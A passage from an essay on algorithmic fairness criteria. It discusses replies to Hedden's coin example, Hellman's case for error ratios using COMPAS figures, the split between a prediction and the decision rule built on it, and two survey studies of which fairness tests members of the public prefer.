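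Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi gave a different reply in *People Are Not Coins* (2022). Hedden's predictor judges each person only by a fact about that person's own coin, whereas most classifiers judge people by what happened to others with similar records. Viganò and her colleagues regard these as morally different practices, so criteria that are unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people. This difference matters because a defendant can reasonably ask why other people's arrests should count, but the reply does not establish which criterion is right.

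Benjamin Eva's *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (2022) proposes a criterion that the coin predictor passes. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. In the example, both groups have an average score of 50% and a base rate of 50%, so both differences are zero. The criterion would catch a score that exaggerates a real gap between groups, but it would miss one that has the right average for each group and ranks the people within one group at random.

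### Hellman's defense of error ratios

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman had already argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that error rates matter to fairness. She argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness mainly concerns how to treat them. Any decision maker has to balance false positives against false negatives, and the balance reflects how bad they consider each. If a tool's balance differs between two groups, using it may give more weight to one group's interests. Hellman treats such a difference as a sign of possible unfairness that calls for further inquiry.

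COMPAS, for example, made about 1.5 wrongful flags for each missed rearrest among Black defendants and about 0.8 among white defendants. A court that acted on these flags would in effect accept more wrongful detentions per missed rearrest for Black defendants than for white defendants.

The ratio can mislead for the same reasons as the rates. The coin predictor makes three false positives for each false negative in room A and one for each in room B, but this difference doesn't come from valuing anyone differently. Ratios of error counts also depend on base rates. The college's 80% classifier has equal error rates in both groups, but for every three wrongful rejections it makes two wrongful admissions in group A and seven in group B. These examples refute a rule that every tool must have equal error ratios, but they are consistent with Hellman's more cautious claim.

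Her distinction between belief and treatment also limits what Long and Hedden can show. Baumann similarly separates a prediction from the rule that turns it into a decision. Even if a score describes everyone's risk correctly, a court can choose a cutoff that places most of the burden on one group when supervision or a later cutoff would have done nearly as well. Calibration tests only the score, so it can't show whether the court chose a good cutoff or whether it should detain people at that level of risk.

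### Which test people prefer

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause showed members of the public the decisions of pairs of algorithms and asked which was more discriminatory. The researchers chose each new pair based on the participant's earlier answers, to identify the definition of fairness that best matched that person's choices. Demographic parity was the best match most often, both for predicting crime and for predicting skin cancer. This remained true when the researchers explained the alternatives and made them easier to compare.

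The skin cancer result is a reason not to choose a fairness test by vote, since equal rates are a poor goal for diagnosis. Participants may have responded to the most visible difference between the algorithms.

In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (2020), Galen Harrison and colleagues gave each of 502 online workers a more direct choice between two models for deciding bail. One model equalized a property across races, such as accuracy, the false positive rate or the share of defendants granted bail, but let a second property differ. The other equalized the second property and let the first differ. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but no preference was overwhelming, and in every trade-off a sizable minority strongly preferred the opposite side.

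Participants in the two studies answered different questions, so the results do not contradict each other. Both groups were recruited online and had nothing at stake in the decisions. Defendants, or patients waiting for a diagnosis, might answer differently, and surveying them would be more useful to a court or hospital that has to defend its choice of test to them.
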